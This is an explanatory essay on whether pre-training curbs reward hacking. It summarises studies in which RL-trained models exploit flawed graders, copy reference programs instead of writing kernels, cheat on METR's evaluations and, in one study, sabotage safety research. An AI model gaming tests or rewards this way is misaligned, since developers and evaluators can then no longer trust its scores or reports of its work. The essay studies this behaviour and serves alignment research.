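Coding tasks make it simple to test whether a good starting point is enough to prevent reward exploitation, because researchers can check solutions with tests that the policy can't influence. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on programming problems with a deliberately flawed grader. The model could earn the maximum reward by solving the problem or by exploiting the flaw. The researchers counted an answer as reward hacking if it exploited the flaw and its solution was wrong.

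| Training | Correct solutions | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 45.4% | 49.8% |
| With an ordinary KL penalty | 40.7% | 0.0% |
| With the researchers' own penalty | 44.2% | 0.2% |

Starting from a pre-trained model didn't prevent exploitation by itself. In the researchers' tests, the starting model never exploited the grader, but after further training it did so in about half of its answers. When the researchers explicitly prohibited this in the trained policy's instructions, the rate was 53.6%.

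An ordinary KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the starting model, eliminated the hacking but also most of the improvement in accuracy. A proposed alternative applies the KL penalty only to answers written without the special instructions used in training, which leaves the policy freer to change when those instructions are present. It kept most of the gain in accuracy. Accuracy varied by several points between runs, so the ranking of the methods on that measure is uncertain, but this variation is far too small to explain the difference in hacking.

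The formula for π* suggests why a KL penalty can work well here. An exploit earns the same reward as a correct solution, and outputs with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities under π*. Suppose the starting model solves a problem 40% of the time and exploits the grader one time in a million. Under π*, correct solutions still outnumber exploits by 400,000 to 1, whatever the value of β. On a problem the model can't solve, the only alternatives to the exploit are failed attempts, which earn less, so the exploit can come to dominate, as in the two-output example. The starting model's rate of honest success therefore matters as much as its rate of cheating.

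Without a penalty for cheating, a policy that always cheats earns as much reward as one that always solves the problem, and which one develops depends on the course of training. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied this in 325 training runs of two sizes of Qwen3 on similar programming tasks. They measured when hacking became dominant, meaning the first training step at which at least half of the policy's answers were hacks.

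Deng and colleagues found that policies that hacked less at the start did not reliably hold out for longer. One policy with a higher initial rate of hacking took much longer to reach the halfway mark than another with a lower rate. This suggests that starting far from exploits was not the main protection in their setting. The initial rate may still matter in other settings, since they cite earlier work in which it was informative.

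Changes to the training procedure had large effects even with the same starting policy. Sampling more answers per problem could make hacking start sooner, probably because the policy was more likely to find a rare exploit. The 325 runs produced over 19.3 million answers, or about 59,000 per run. An exploit with a constant probability of one in a million per answer would appear in only about 6% of runs of that length, while one with a probability of one in ten thousand would appear in nearly all of them. Rarity therefore gives more protection in a short run than the formula for the best policy implies, but that protection weakens with longer training.

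The order of the problems also affected when hacking became dominant. Deng and colleagues simulated the training process to choose four orderings, which in real training runs delayed this point by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard orderings. Hacking became dominant earlier when training started with easy problems than with many other orderings. The researchers suggest this is because the hard problems come later, when few correct solutions are available to compete with exploits.

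### Whether a stronger model cheats less

Honest solutions and exploits also competed in *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025), which reports that a stronger starting model reduced hacking. The researchers trained language models to write kernels, small programs that perform calculations on graphics processors. The reward depended on whether a kernel was correct and how much faster it ran than a reference program. In early experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, the policy frequently reused the reference program instead of writing a kernel.

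They attribute this to the tasks being too hard for the model. Their training method, GRPO, compares each answer with others to the same problem:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If one answer in a group of 16 earns a reward by cheating and the rest earn nothing, the cheating answer has an advantage of 3.9, however small the reward is. If eight of the other answers are correct and earn the same reward, the cheating answer's advantage is only 0.9. An exploit therefore gets much less reinforcement when the model often succeeds honestly.

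Baronio and colleagues switched to a larger model, QwQ-32B, as "a stronger prior", but it still found exploits. On tasks that combined several operations, it rewrote the simple ones and relied on the existing library for the one worth optimising, leaving it unchanged. The team then gave such answers no reward.

This comparison is anecdotal and uncontrolled. The two models differed in size and post-training as well as in what they had learned from text, and the team doesn't report how often each one cheated. If the larger model did cheat less, it wasn't because a KL penalty kept it near its starting point, since that penalty was set to zero. It may simply have been better at writing kernels.

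Changing the difficulty of the tasks while keeping the model fixed is a cleaner test of their explanation. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that training on easier programming problems slowed reward hacking and reduced its overall rate. Doubling the training from 400 to 800 steps, to check whether the policies just needed more time to learn the exploit, hardly changed the rate. This supports the idea that policies are less likely to learn an exploit when they can earn reward honestly. Pre-training could plausibly help by making more tasks easy for the policy, but developers tend to give more capable models harder tasks, which could remove the benefit.

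### Learning how to cheat

Pre-training also teaches a policy about software and tests, including how people have evaded tests. In the Bayesian formula, this knowledge raises the probability of an exploit under π_0. It can also let a policy carry out exploits that a weaker model couldn't.

Very capable models still cheat. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software tools. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR normally counts an attempt that breaks the rules as a failure.

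The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. According to R&D World, it was 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure, over 270 hours when it counted as success, and 71 hours (with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours) when METR discarded the cheating attempts. METR considers none of these figures robust. Discarding the attempts removed the data for several of the longest tasks, so cheating was evidently common on at least some of them. That fits Baronio and colleagues' explanation, but the evaluation can't show where the behaviour came from, because GPT-5.6 Sol had extensive later training and METR had no version with different pre-training to compare.

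Experiments that change what a model reads about cheating come closer to isolating the effect of knowledge. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* continued training a pre-trained model on ordinary pre-training text mixed with 1% synthetic documents describing exploits, then used reinforcement learning in real coding environments vulnerable to those exploits. The model learned to cheat and went on to show other harmful behaviour, including sabotage of safety research. The documents gave the model knowledge that might otherwise have come from ordinary pre-training, but this set-up alone doesn't show how much they contributed.

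Training on text about cheating can affect a model's inclination to cheat as well as its knowledge of how to do it. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed whether Anthropic's model Claude tends to exploit rewards, without demonstrating how. This could either increase or decrease reward hacking. They describe the work as preliminary, but if the result holds up, the content of pre-training text could determine whether pre-training makes a policy more or less likely to cheat.

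*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), the largest controlled experiment on this question, trained four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and about 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on ordinary text, and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which described AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

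The researchers then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions and asked what an AI assistant would do. They had written synthetic documents about some of the scenarios and withheld others to see whether the effects would generalise. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action:

| Pre-training text | Scenarios covered by the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
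| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

Documents about good behaviour had a large effect, including on scenarios they didn't cover, while documents about bad behaviour had a small effect that didn't generalise. A model choosing at random would pick the harmful action half the time, so the change from 45% to 51% could partly reflect weaker preferences of any kind.

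Adding the good examples only during the last 10% of base-model training gave most of the benefit. The benefit also lasted through later training on demonstrations and preferences. After that training, with a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on text about good behaviour chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

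These figures measure stated choices, and a policy may still discover an exploit under reinforcement learning even if its stated choice was not to use one. All four models had about the same amount of generative pre-training, so the differences come from its content. Removing accounts of bad behaviour may not be the best way to improve that content, because after later training, the model pre-trained on extra accounts of AI systems behaving badly chose harmful actions less often than the one pre-trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a behaviour may make it easier for later training to correct.
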